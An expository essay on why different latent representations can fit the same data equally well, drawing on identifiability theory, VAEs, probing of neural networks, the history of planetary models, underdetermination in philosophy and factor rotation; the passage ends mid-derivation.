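# Degeneracy of latent models: why different internal representations can fit the same data equally well

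## Latent variables and what it means for two models to fit equally well

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model that helps explain what people observe. Observations can test only a model's predictions about observable things, and very different sets of latent variables can yield exactly the same predictions. Degeneracy, in this sense, means that several different internal representations meet the same standard of fit. (Machine-learning papers also use the word for an unrelated fault, in which a representation collapses to a constant.) Earth-centred and Sun-centred models of the planets are a famous old example. A modern example is the trained neural network, whose internal values researchers would like to read as a picture of the world.

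### Latent-variable models

In the usual notation, x stands for everything observed, such as one photograph, and z for the latent variables. The model has two ingredients. The prior p(z) gives the probability of each value of z before anyone has looked at the data. The conditional distribution p(x|z) gives the probability of each possible observation when z has a particular value. Since nobody knows which z lay behind a given x, the calculation runs over all of them and weights each by its prior probability:

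p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz

If z is discrete, a sum replaces the integral. The result, p(x), is the probability that the model as a whole assigns to an observation.

Suppose a video camera is pointed at a ball on a table. Here z is the ball's position, orientation and velocity at some moment, and x is the pixel values. A commenter on the LessWrong post *z is not the cause of x* uses nearly the same example. The prior describes where balls on that table tend to be and how fast they tend to roll. The conditional distribution describes the optics and sensor noise. Integrating over z gives the probability of a particular image across all the ball's possible states. A single frame does not contain the velocity, which is one good reason to include z in the model.

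Nothing in the formula requires z to be real, though it is natural to think of it that way in this example because there is a ball. The post argues that one could train a model of this kind to fit the data as closely as one likes "without the hidden variables z meaning anything at all". The commenter thinks it is sometimes useful to regard z as the cause of x, but grants that the mathematics does not establish whether it is.

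Training uses only the observations x, because latent variables are part of the model and not part of the dataset (Kingma and Welling, 2019, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*). The most common method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model's numerical parameters θ to raise the sum of log p(x) over the dataset. Testing computes the same sum on observations held back from training. Both use p(x), from which z has already been integrated out. Two models with the same p(x) therefore get the same score on every dataset, however different their latent variables are.

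### A coin with a hidden number behind it

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give a simple example in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Someone tosses a possibly biased coin many times. The obvious model has one parameter, the probability θ of heads, which we can learn from enough tosses.

Now suppose that the tosses come from a computer simulation. For each toss the program draws a number z from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if z is above 0 and "tails" otherwise. Only the printout is observable. The probability of heads is

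P(heads) = P(z > 0) = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t. With μ = 1 and σ = 2 this is Φ(0.5), or about 0.691. With μ = 2 and σ = 4 it is Φ(0.5) again. The data fix the ratio μ/σ and nothing else about the two parameters, and a billion further tosses would not separate (1, 2) from (2, 4). The hidden numbers do differ: among tosses that land heads, z averages about 2.0 under the first pair of parameters and about 4.0 under the second.

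### Equivalence and identifiability

Two models are observationally equivalent when they assign the same probabilities to all observable data, so equivalence depends on which variables are observed. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), the data include class labels c, and two models are equivalent only if they agree on p(x|c) for every class. This is stricter than requiring them to agree on p(x), because two models could produce the same overall distribution of images but divide it differently among the classes.

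A model is identifiable when no two different settings of its parameters are observationally equivalent. That is, if θ₁ and θ₂ give the same distribution over x, then θ₁ = θ₂. The plain coin model meets this definition, but the simulated one does not. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, so a better algorithm cannot supply it. They also concede that the definition concerns parameters, and that people stretch it when they call latent variables identifiable. In the simulation, even someone who knew μ and σ exactly would learn from a "heads" only that z was above 0.

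Strict identifiability is often unnecessary. In the coin simulation, multiplying every z by the same positive constant multiplies μ and σ by that constant and changes nothing observable, so the model is identifiable up to a positive rescaling. The ambiguity is like not knowing whether a length is in inches or centimetres. In general, a model is identifiable up to a transformation when the data determine its latent variables except for a stated kind of change. How useful this is depends on the kind of change. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the case where each learned variable matches one true variable, apart from order and scale, and a weaker case where only whole groups of variables match. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, work with linear maps, rigid maps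 and signed permutations.

| Identifiable up to | What two equivalent models may disagree about | What they must share |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | The order and the signs of the variables | Each variable, on the same scale |
| Permutation and a separate invertible function for each variable | The order, and the scale of each variable, which may stretch unevenly | Each variable on its own |
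| Block-wise map | The order of the groups, and how each group is laid out inside | The information in each group |
| Rigid map | Rotation, reflection and shift | The distances between the representations of any two inputs |
| Invertible linear map | Any reversible mixing of the variables by weighted sums | Which quantities a linear formula can recover |

The lower rows matter most for neural networks. If the data determine a representation only up to a rotation, the fit does not support a statement such as "the third coordinate stands for colour", because in an equally good model that coordinate points in a different direction.

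Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "identifiable" that are often confused. Statistical identifiability means that every training run that reaches the optimum arrives at the same representation, up to the stated transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches some hidden component of the process that produced the data. They trace the second meaning to the economists Koopmans and Reiersøl, who asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated a given distribution. For example, everyone who fits a straight line to data from a curved relationship will get the same slope with enough data. The slope is therefore statistically identifiable, but it is not structurally identifiable because it doesn't match any component of the curved process.

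### Neural networks as latent-variable models

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a neural network built directly on the formula for p(x). One network, the decoder, takes a value of z and outputs a distribution over x; the prior is usually a plain Gaussian. The trouble is that with a neural network inside it the integral over z has no usable solution, so nobody can compute p(x) or raise it directly. A second network, the encoder, gets round this. It takes an x and outputs q(z|x), an estimate of which values of z could have produced it. Training then raises a substitute score, the evidence lower bound:

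ELBO = log p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's estimate is from the true distribution of z given x under the model. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). At each training step, the encoder produces a distribution over z for each of several observations, a z is sampled from it, and the decoder assigns a probability to x given that z. The algorithm then adjusts both networks to increase the ELBO.

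Suppose the data are pictures of simple shapes. One VAE might use one latent coordinate for size, another for colour and others for position, while a second VAE might spread information about all three across every coordinate. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, point out that many models share the same p(x) and even the same p(z) but have entirely different latent variables. They add that the second term in the ELBO penalises a model whose true distribution of z given x lies outside what the encoder can express. A restricted encoder can therefore favour some models over others with the same p(x), though this preference comes from the training method and not from the data.

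The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, fits the definition less neatly. It takes a text x and outputs a probability for each possible next token y (a word or a piece of one), so it is a conditional model, p(y|x). Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations or representations, from those of the layer before. The activations are latent variables in the sense that they do not appear in the dataset but help to account for the next token. However, the model has no prior over them and does not draw them at random. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write each layer's activations as a deterministic function of the previous layer's, so for a given text and weights they have exactly one value and there is nothing to integrate over. Researchers can also print every activation, but that does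 not tell them what the numbers represent or whether another network that predicts equally well would compute anything similar.

### Three forms of the problem

Discussions of degeneracy often slide between three situations that need different evidence.

1. One data distribution, different latents. Two models assign the same probabilities to the data and tell different stories about what lies behind them, as with (1, 2) and (2, 4) in the coin simulation. The open question is about the process that produced the data.
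2. One function, different networks. Two networks give the same output for every input and compute it through different internal values. This is a stronger kind of agreement than a match on the training data, since it includes inputs that the data never contained.
3. One network, different explanations. The weights are fixed and everyone can see them. One researcher describes a layer as the place where a language model settles on refusing a request; another describes it as detecting a hostile tone that later layers turn into a refusal. Both accounts may fit every test so far.

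Two explanations of a single network fit equally well if they account equally well for the results of every test researchers have tried on it. A new test may still distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet. Retraining the network ten times and finding the same representation each time would be evidence about whether different networks represent one function in the same way, but it wouldn't help two researchers who disagree about how to explain a single network.

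*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves an exact result about different networks that compute the same function. It considers two networks whose last hidden layers have the same width and whose output scores are linear readouts of those layers. If the scores agree on every input, the two layers must be related by an invertible linear map, or an affine one (a linear map plus a shift) if the readouts include constant terms. The result does not cover earlier layers, and its proof assumes that the hidden values span the whole space and that the readouts discard none of it.

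Differences between representations are also easy to confuse with flat directions in weight space, which are changes to a network's weights that leave its training loss (the error that training reduces) unchanged. The number of flat directions is a poor measure of how many representations fit the data, so it helps to distinguish the weights θ from the representation they produce, as Nelson and colleagues do in their notation. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is black, with value zero, in every image can take any value without changing the loss or any of the network's internal values. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out doubles that unit's value but leaves the network's output the same. This changes the representation, but only trivially.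 Conversely, two networks trained from different random starting points may represent their inputs quite differently even though no flat path connects their weights.

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal values. The researcher runs many inputs through the frozen network, records the values h at one layer, fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b matches the quantity, and checks the fit on fresh inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many properties that probes could extract from language networks, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Success shows that the information is present in a form that a linear formula can extract. Even that conclusion needs a baseline,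 because a probe can learn a good deal on its own. The standard control, which *Excess Separability* (2026) credits to Hewitt and Liang, trains the same probe on randomised labels. The layer may also carry some other quantity that correlates with the target, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes. The network may not use the information, which is why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests using probes only to generate hypotheses. Failure is weak evidence of absence, since the information may be there in a non-linear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. An advantage of linear probes for studying degeneracy is that, if two representations differ by an invertible affine map, every linear probe on one has a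 counterpart on the other that gives the same score for every input, as Lee and Kondor show.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a variable, made to see what follows. In the world, that could mean nudging the ball and watching the pixels. In a network, a researcher overwrites the values at some layer, runs the remaining layers as usual and compares the output with the original. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe on some layer that accurately predicts whether a language model will refuse a prompt. An earlier layer might hold some other concept that influences both the values at this layer and the refusal, in which case the probe would succeed even though this layer contributes nothing to the refusal. Overwriting the layer's values tests whether it contributes. If the rate of refusal changes, the layer influences refusal, at least for the prompts and replacement values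 the researcher tried. The result does not establish that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a refusal). Joshi and colleagues also cite cases where a probe was highly accurate but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change what the model did.

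## Planetary models that predicted the same positions

Before the telescope, astronomers could observe little about a planet beyond its direction in the sky at a given time. Its distance, whether it or the observer was moving, and what drove the motion were latent parts of the model. Rival planetary models therefore explained the same data with different latent variables. They agreed for three reasons. Some were the same geometry written in two ways. Others made predictions that differed by too little for anyone to measure. Still others agreed closely about orbits but differed in scope, as with Kepler's laws and Newton's, where only Newton's also applied to other kinds of motion.

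Astronomers record a planet's direction as a longitude, measured along the Sun's yearly path through the stars, and a latitude above or below that path. A degree contains 60 arcminutes (′) and an arcminute contains 60 arcseconds (″). The full Moon is about 30′ across.

### The same motion written twice

Greek astronomers knew that the Sun and planets move through the sky at an uneven rate, and they wanted to explain this using steady circular motion. One device was the eccentric circle, whose centre lies away from the Earth, so that a body moving steadily round it appears fastest when it is nearest. Another was the epicycle, a small circle whose centre travels round a larger one, the deferent, with the Earth in the middle. Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, credit Apollonius with proving that the two devices are equivalent if the epicycle turns as fast as the deferent and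 in the opposite direction.

In modern notation, the proof uses an arrow R(t) of fixed length that turns steadily and an arrow c that never changes. On the eccentric circle, c runs from the Earth to the centre and R(t) from the centre to the planet, so the planet is at c + R(t). With the epicycle, R(t) runs from the Earth to the moving centre and c from there to the planet, so the planet is at R(t) + c. This second arrow always points the same way because the two rotations cancel. The planet's direction and distance are therefore the same in both models at every moment, and better observations of the planet can't distinguish between the models.

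The same argument applies to the much more famous dispute over whether the Earth moves. Copernicus had the Earth and the planets circle the Sun. Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer whose measurements Kepler later used, published a system in 1588 in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Let s(t) be the arrow from the Earth to the Sun and p(t) the arrow from the Sun to Mars. In both systems, Mars lies at s(t) + p(t) from the Earth. The lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014) quote Kepler as saying that, for practical purposes, these two systems and Ptolemy's are equivalent "to a hair's breadth".

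Tycho's and Copernicus's systems differ only in what they predict about the stars. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year (parallax), and the Earth's velocity should change the direction from which starlight seems to arrive (aberration). James Bradley discovered aberration in the late 1720s, a shift of about 20″, and Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838, at about a third of an arcsecond. A model with a stationary Earth could still fit these observations if every star, and the light travelling from it, had the same yearly motion as the Sun, but this would only be a change of coordinates.

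Ptolemy's system left even more undetermined. Only a planet's direction mattered, so multiplying the sizes of its deferent and epicycle by the same number made no visible difference, much as scaling μ and σ together made none in the coin simulation. If Mars's deferent and epicycle are scaled until the epicycle is the size of the Sun's orbit, the arrangement becomes Tycho's.

Astronomers could also add more circles. If the plane of the orbit is treated as the complex plane and T is the period, the position of a planet on a closed orbit is

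z(t) = Σ cₙ e^(2πi n t/T), summed over all whole numbers n.

Each term is a steady circular motion of radius |cₙ| that completes |n| turns per period, backwards if n is negative. The sum is a Fourier series, and with enough terms such a sum can approximate any continuous closed orbit to any desired accuracy. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) points out the correspondence with epicycles, and *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (2008) identifies the n = 0 term with the eccentric offset, n = 1 with the deferent and n = 2 with the epicycle. For an elliptical orbit of small eccentricity e, with the Sun at the origin, the offset is 3e/2 of the main radius and the epicycle's radius is e/2 of it. For Mars, these fractions are about 0.14 and 0.047.

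Circles on circles would fit a square orbit too, so their fit to Mars is no evidence that Mars moves on circles. A fit with very few circles would be more impressive, but the circles are hard to count consistently. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* observes that some of Ptolemy's constructions introduced several Fourier terms at once, while Copernicus counted each term as a separate epicycle, so Ptolemy's total looked smaller than it was.

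### Models that differed by a few arcminutes

Kepler's model of a planet has two parts. The orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times (the area law). The eccentricity e is the distance from the centre of the ellipse to the Sun, as a fraction of half the long axis. The mean anomaly M is the angle the planet would have covered since perihelion, its closest approach to the Sun, if it had moved at a constant rate. Seen from the Sun, the planet's true angle from perihelion is

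M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M,

plus terms of order e³ and smaller.

Ptolemy's model, with the Sun in place of the Earth, uses a circle and an equant, a point from which the planet appears to move at a constant rate. Suppose that the circle has radius 1, with the Sun at a distance e_S on one side of its centre and the equant at a distance e_E on the other. From the equant, the planet's angle is simply M. Moving the viewpoint to the centre adds e_E sin M, up to terms of third order, and gives an angle θ₀. Moving it on to the Sun adds e_S sin θ₀ + ½e_S² sin 2θ₀. When θ₀ is written in terms of M, the angle at the Sun is

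M + (e_S + e_E) sin M + ½e_S(e_S + e_E) sin 2M,

the expression that *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026), part of a series of posts on the history of astronomy, uses to compare these models. Ptolemy put the centre halfway between the other two points. With e_S = e_E = e the last term is e² sin 2M, against (5/4)e² sin 2M for the area law.

A third model keeps Kepler's ellipse but uses its empty focus (the one without the Sun) as the equant. The angle ν at the Sun then satisfies tan(ν/2) = [(1+e)/(1−e)] tan(M/2), and its expansion begins M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M, the same as for Ptolemy's circle. Moore and colleagues show why the empty focus is nearly an equant under Kepler's laws. The planet's least angular speed around it is 1 − e² times its greatest, a difference of less than one per cent for Mars.

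To second order, both equant models therefore differ from Kepler's position by (e²/4) sin 2M, which is greatest when M is 45°, 135° and so on. Mars had an eccentricity of 0.09304 in 1600, according to the lecture notes on Kepler. At M = 45°, the 2e sin M term, which the models share, puts Mars 7.5° ahead of steady motion. The next term adds 37.2′ under the area law and 29.8′ with an equant, a gap of about 7.4′. For the Earth, with e near 0.0167, the gap is about 14″. The table compares several models on the same basis, including two that appear below.

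| Model | Path | Moves steadily around | Coefficient of sin 2M | Greatest gap for Mars, to second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's area law | Ellipse | No fixed point | (5/4)e² | None |
| Plain eccentric circle | Circle | Its own centre, 2e from the Sun | 2e² | 22′ |
| Ptolemy's equant | Circle | A point e beyond the centre | e² | 7.4′ |
| Ward's ellipse | Ellipse | The empty focus | e² | 7.4′ |
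| Equant with unequal division, e_S : e_E = 5 : 3 | Circle | A point ¾e beyond the centre | (5/4)e² | None |

In a full calculation with the same eccentricity in every model, the largest gap for Mars is about 7.8′ for the ellipse with an equant and 8.9′ for the circle with an equant. Kepler found that Ptolemy's model came within 8′. Moore and colleagues report that Tycho's measurements were good to 1′ or 2′, which was accurate enough to count against both equant models for Mars but not nearly accurate enough for the Earth. For Jupiter, whose eccentricity is about 0.048, the gap would have been 2′, at the limit of Tycho's accuracy.

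The case against the equant therefore depended on which planets existed and how accurately astronomers measured their positions. Kepler remarked that Ptolemy claimed no accuracy finer than 10′ (quoted on the website Kepler's Discovery), and Ptolemy's model of Mars was accurate enough by that standard. Bracco and Provost (2009), in *Had the planet Mars not existed*, suggest that without Mars the equant would have been the "standard model" of planetary motion for some time.

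### A model with the right directions and the wrong distances

Before he arrived at the ellipse, Kepler tried a circle with an equant and fitted the position of the circle's centre to the data. This model, which he called his vicarious hypothesis, had four unknowns: the two distances e_S and e_E, the direction of aphelion (the planet's farthest point from the Sun), and a time when Mars was there. He determined them from four observations of Mars at opposition, when the Earth lies directly between the Sun and Mars. Mars then has the same longitude from the Earth as from the Sun, so each observation gives its direction from the Sun even if its distance is unknown.

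No direct method of solution existed, so Kepler guessed the direction and time of aphelion, used the equant to place Mars at each of the four dates, and checked whether the four points lay on one circle. He adjusted the direction until they did, then checked whether the circle's centre lay on the line between the Sun and the equant. If it didn't, he adjusted the time and started again. He complained of having gone through this at least seventy times. When the historian Owen Gingerich later programmed the procedure, his computer needed nine trials. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* relates Gingerich's explanation that Kepler repeated the work as his data improved.

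Kepler checked the model against eight other oppositions and found an average error of about 50″ and a maximum of 2′12″, according to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova*. The expansion explains why the errors were so small. His e_S was 0.11332 and his total, e_S + e_E, was 0.18564. The coefficient of sin 2M is then 0.0105, while the area law gives 0.0108, a difference of about 1′. A circle whose centre divides the total distance in the ratio 5 to 3 matches the area law's longitudes to second order, and Kepler had come close to that ratio by trial and error.

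The distances were wrong, however. Kepler discovered this from the latitudes, because the latitude of Mars looks larger when Mars is nearer. He knew the tilt of its orbit and the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so he could solve the triangle of Sun, Earth and Mars. He concluded that the centre of the orbit lay between 0.08000 and 0.09943 of the radius from the Sun, whereas the vicarious hypothesis put it at 0.11332. Longitudes measured away from opposition, which do depend on distance, agreed with the latitudes. Half of 0.18564 is 0.09282, which is within the range, so Kepler moved the centre back to the midpoint. That corrected the distances but produced errors of up to 8′ in longitude, and no position of the centre of a circular orbit satisfied both tests.

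Kepler could not have found the fault from opposition longitudes, however many he collected, because they are insensitive to the quantity the model had wrong. A different kind of observation revealed it at once. After rejecting the model, Kepler still used it to calculate the longitude of Mars as seen from the Sun, which it gave correctly to about 2′.

### Boulliau, Ward and the area law

Astronomers accepted Kepler's ellipse sooner than his area law. Finding a planet's position from the area law requires solving M = E − e sin E for the angle E. No finite formula does this, so astronomers had to use successive approximation, which many of them disliked. The French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau accepted the ellipse in his *Astronomia philolaica* (1645) but rejected the area law and Kepler's physics. He derived the motion from circles on the surface of a cone instead. In the recorded lecture course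 *Philosophy 167*, Smith (2014) says that Boulliau noticed at the last moment that his results for Mars didn't match Kepler's, and used the area law in that first publication without telling his readers.

Seth Ward, professor of astronomy at Oxford, argued in 1653 that Boulliau's cone was equivalent to an ellipse with an equant at the empty focus. The biographical entry *Ward Seth* accepts the equivalence, but *Ward, Seth* (2007), in the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers, calls it mistaken. Boulliau replied in 1657 that Ward's model would misplace Mars by over 7′, while his own cone misplaced it by 2.5′. His figure for Ward's model is close to the 7.4′ calculated above.

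Boulliau also offered a correction. The astronomer finds where uniform motion about the empty focus would put the planet on the ellipse, and draws a line through that point, perpendicular to the long axis, out to the circle that encloses the ellipse. A line from the empty focus to this point on the circle crosses the ellipse at the planet's corrected position. This increases the planet's angle at the empty focus by about (e²/4) sin 2M, which is the missing term. The corrected model agreed with Kepler's to second order in e and needed no successive approximation. The English astronomer Vincent Wing devised more alternatives, and by 1657, in Smith's judgement, astronomers had three rivals to the area law with essentially the same accuracy. Curtis Wilson, in *From Kepler's laws, so-called, to universal gravitation* (1970), concludes that Kepler's planetary theory was still basically hypothetical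 before Newton.

More models come close to matching the planets' positions than seventeenth-century astronomers knew. Moore and colleagues construct egg-shaped orbits on which the area law holds exactly about the Sun and the angular speed is exactly constant about another point. One of these orbits has an eccentricity of 1/11, close to that of Mars, and its only irregularity is a jump in the third derivative of the motion at perihelion.

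### Equal on orbits, unequal in reach

In the 1680s, Newton gave a reason to prefer the area law even without more accurate longitudes. He showed that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times whenever the force on it points towards the Sun. Boulliau's construction departs slightly from this rule, so it would require a sideways force with no obvious source in the solar system.

Bracco and Provost show that even in the old equant model, the form of the law depends on whether it describes a planet's speed or its acceleration. To first order in the eccentricity, a planet with an equant obeys the area law, and two descriptions fit a single orbit equally well. One gives the planet's speed as K/r, where r is its distance from the Sun, and the other gives its acceleration towards the Sun as α/r². Kepler favoured a speed law because he supposed that the Sun pushes the planets along.

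The two laws differ if each must use the same constant for every planet. A universal K would make a planet's period grow as the square of its distance from the Sun, while a universal α makes it grow as the distance to the power 3/2, which is Kepler's third law. Mars orbits at 1.524 times the Earth's distance and takes 1.881 years. K is proportional to the distance squared divided by the period, so it is 23 per cent larger for Mars than for the Earth, while α is proportional to the distance cubed divided by the period squared and is the same for both. The speed law can still fit the data with a separate K for each planet, but it then cannot predict an unmeasured period from a planet's distance.

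Newton's law also covers the fall of a stone, the paths of comets and the pull of the planets on one another. Because of those pulls, the planets don't follow Kepler's ellipses exactly, so Kepler's and Newton's laws are not strictly observationally equivalent. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. A catalogue of fitted ellipses could have recorded those irregularities, but it gave no way to calculate the position of an unseen planet.

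### Does evidence always leave a choice?

Philosophers call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence, and usually trace it to the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates two ideas that both men treated as one. Holist underdetermination arises because scientists can only test hypotheses in groups, so a failed prediction doesn't show which hypothesis is wrong. Contrastive underdetermination occurs when the same evidence supports rival theories equally well.

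Tycho's attempt to measure the distance of Mars shows why the holist point matters in practice. In Ptolemy's system Mars is always farther away than the Sun, while in Copernicus's and Tycho's it comes nearer at opposition. A nearby planet should shift slightly against the stars as the Earth or the heavens turn. Physics Today (2011) describes how Tycho looked for this shift, corrected his readings with a table for the bending of light in the atmosphere, and found the value he expected for a nearby Mars. The table was wrong and had produced the whole effect, so he reached a correct conclusion about the distance of Mars because of an error in an assumption he wasn't testing. The true shift is under half an arcminute, too small for his instruments to detect.

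The best-known example of the contrastive version comes from Bas van Fraassen. Newton believed in absolute space. His mechanics can be combined with the claim that the centre of the solar system is at rest in that space, or that it moves through it at some constant velocity v. Each choice of v gives a different theory, but all of them predict the same relative motions and hence the same observations. Van Fraassen concluded that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about what people can observe. A natural response is that v is surplus and a better formulation would drop it, leaving one theory where there seemed to be infinitely many. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reply that there is no guarantee that such a formulation exists in every case.

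Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made the most influential attack on the thesis in 1991. According to the course handout *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), they rejected both the claim that every successful theory has empirically equivalent rivals and the claim that any conceivable evidence leaves the choice of theory radically open. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) defines two theories as empirically equivalent when they have the same observational consequences. But what counts as observable depends on the available instruments, and theories yield predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, which also change. Theories found equivalent at one time may therefore not be equivalent later. Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same consequences need not have the same support, because evidence can support a theory indirectly. For example,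 the fall of a stone isn't a consequence of Kepler's ellipses, but it gives them some support because Newton's law accounts for both.

Their reply fits the history of Mars very well. The equant was as good as the ellipse at an accuracy of 10′ and plainly worse at 2′. Astronomers could not distinguish the Copernican model from the Tychonic one until they had telescopes good enough to measure the stars. The reply does not help with the epicycle and the eccentric circle, because no instrument can separate c + R(t) from R(t) + c. It is sensible to conclude that those two models always described the same planetary motion. Even when equivalence is temporary, the reply does not guarantee that a decisive instrument will arrive. Astronomers waited about 140 years for the detection of aberration.

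### How far the comparison with learned models goes

A neural network's predictions can be as insensitive to a latent variable as opposition longitudes are to the distance of Mars. In that case, more data of the same kind won't help determine the variable, but a new kind of measurement may. Rotating a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the weights applied to it is like exchanging an eccentric circle for an epicycle. Two networks with the same score on a finite test set may match only as closely as Ptolemy's and Kepler's models did at 10′. The contrast between K and α also suggests checking whether a network, including those researchers have trained on planetary orbits, uses one quantity across many cases or fits a new one to each.

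The comparison with neural networks fails in some important respects. Astronomers chose what each quantity in a planetary model represented. Kepler, for example, knew which number was the distance from the Sun to the centre of the orbit, so he could tell that latitudes would test it. Nobody labels a network's activations, so a researcher has to propose a meaning for them before testing anything.

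The vicarious hypothesis also had only four adjustable numbers, and four observations were enough to determine them. A large neural network has millions or billions of weights, and training produces one of many possible solutions without anyone having argued for it over the others.

Researchers can intervene on any internal value of a trained network to learn how it produces its output, whereas Kepler could not move Mars to another orbit and watch what happened. But to learn whether the network's latent variables match the process that produced the data, researchers, like Kepler, need evidence from outside their model.

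## How latent variables can be changed without changing the data

In both the coin simulation and Ptolemy's system, the data left a scale undetermined. A modeller can remove this freedom by fixing the prior, as people who build VAEs do when they set p(z) to a standard Gaussian. With two or more latent variables, however, a great deal of freedom remains even when the prior is fixed.

### The core argument

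Let T be an invertible map that turns one latent value into another and leaves the prior unchanged, so that T(z) has the distribution p(z) whenever z does. Take any model with prior p(z) and conditional distribution p(x|z). Now build a second model that has the same prior but uses p(x|T(z)) in place of p(x|z). Its probability for an observation is

p′(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|T(z)) dz.

A latent variable model with prior p(z) and decoder p(x|z) can be changed into a second model by replacing the decoder with p(x|T(z)), where T is an invertible map that preserves the prior. The second model's probability for x is the average of p(x|T(z)) over values of z from the prior. Because u = T(z) has the same distribution as z, this average equals ∫ p(u) p(x|u) du, which is p(x). The two models are therefore observationally equivalent, as Kumar and Poole point out. If the first model represents a picture with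 the latent value u, the second represents it with T⁻¹(u). If the decoder is a neural network, T amounts to a few extra layers in front of it.

Suppose a set of pictures shows squares that are small or large and blue or red, with all four kinds equally common. One model tosses a fair coin a for the size and another fair coin b for the colour. A second model also uses a for the size, but b determines whether the colour matches the size, with blue matching small and red matching large. Both models use two independent fair coins and produce each kind of picture a quarter of the time. Changing a while holding b fixed changes only the size in the first model, but both the size and the colour in the second. The frequencies of the four pictures are no reason to prefer the first model, though most people would call the second contrived.

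### Factor rotation

Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which treats a set of measurements as weighted sums of hidden factors plus noise:

x = Az + n

Here z is a list of independent standard Gaussian factors, A is a matrix of weights and n is the noise. The measurements are then also Gaussian, so their mean and covariance matrix determine their distribution. The covariance matrix is AAᵀ plus the covariance of the noise.

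Take two measurements and let A be diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Before noise, x₁ = 2z₁ and x₂ = z₂, so the covariance matrix is diag(4, 1). Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees before applying A. The equations become

x₁ = 1.41z₁ − 1.41z₂
x₂ = 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂

The variance of x₁ is 2 + 2 = 4 and that of x₂ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, so the matrix is diag(4, 1) again. The noise adds the same amount to both versions.

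If x₁ and x₂ are people's scores on two tests, measured from the average, the first model has a separate ability for each test. The second has a general ability that raises both scores and another factor that raises the second score and lowers the first. Without noise, someone who scores 2 and 1 has factors (1, 1) in the first model and (1.41, 0) in the second. Testing more people won't show which model is right, and rotating the factors by any angle other than 45 degrees gives another model with the same fit.

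The freedom grows quickly with the number of measurements. For n measurements and n factors, the covariance matrix contains n(n+1)/2 separate numbers, while A contains n². The difference, n(n−1)/2, is the number of angles needed to describe a rotation in n dimensions, which is one for two measurements and 45 for ten.

### Why non-Gaussian sources remove the rotation

The rotation cannot be detected because independent standard Gaussians produce a perfectly round cloud of points, which independent non-Gaussian variables do not. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings. Independent component analysis (ICA) does this by assuming that the sources are independent and that at most one is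 Gaussian.

Suppose two independent sources are each uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, so each has a variance of 1. Plotted against each other, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the covariance matrix does not change. But they are no longer independent, because when the first reaches its maximum of 2.45, the second must be 0. The positions of the corners show how far the square has been rotated, except for multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder the sources or flip their signs.

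A short calculation covers smooth distributions. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the sources' densities, and suppose that turning the sources (s₁, s₂) by an angle θ gives new coordinates (u₁, u₂) that are also independent. Turning back, s₁ = u₁ cos θ + u₂ sin θ and s₂ = −u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ, so the log density of the new coordinates is ℓ₁(s₁) + ℓ₂(s₂). If u₁ and u₂ are independent, this must also equal a function of u₁ alone plus a function of u₂ alone. Differentiating such a sum once by u₁ and once by u₂ gives zero, so

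sin θ cos θ [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

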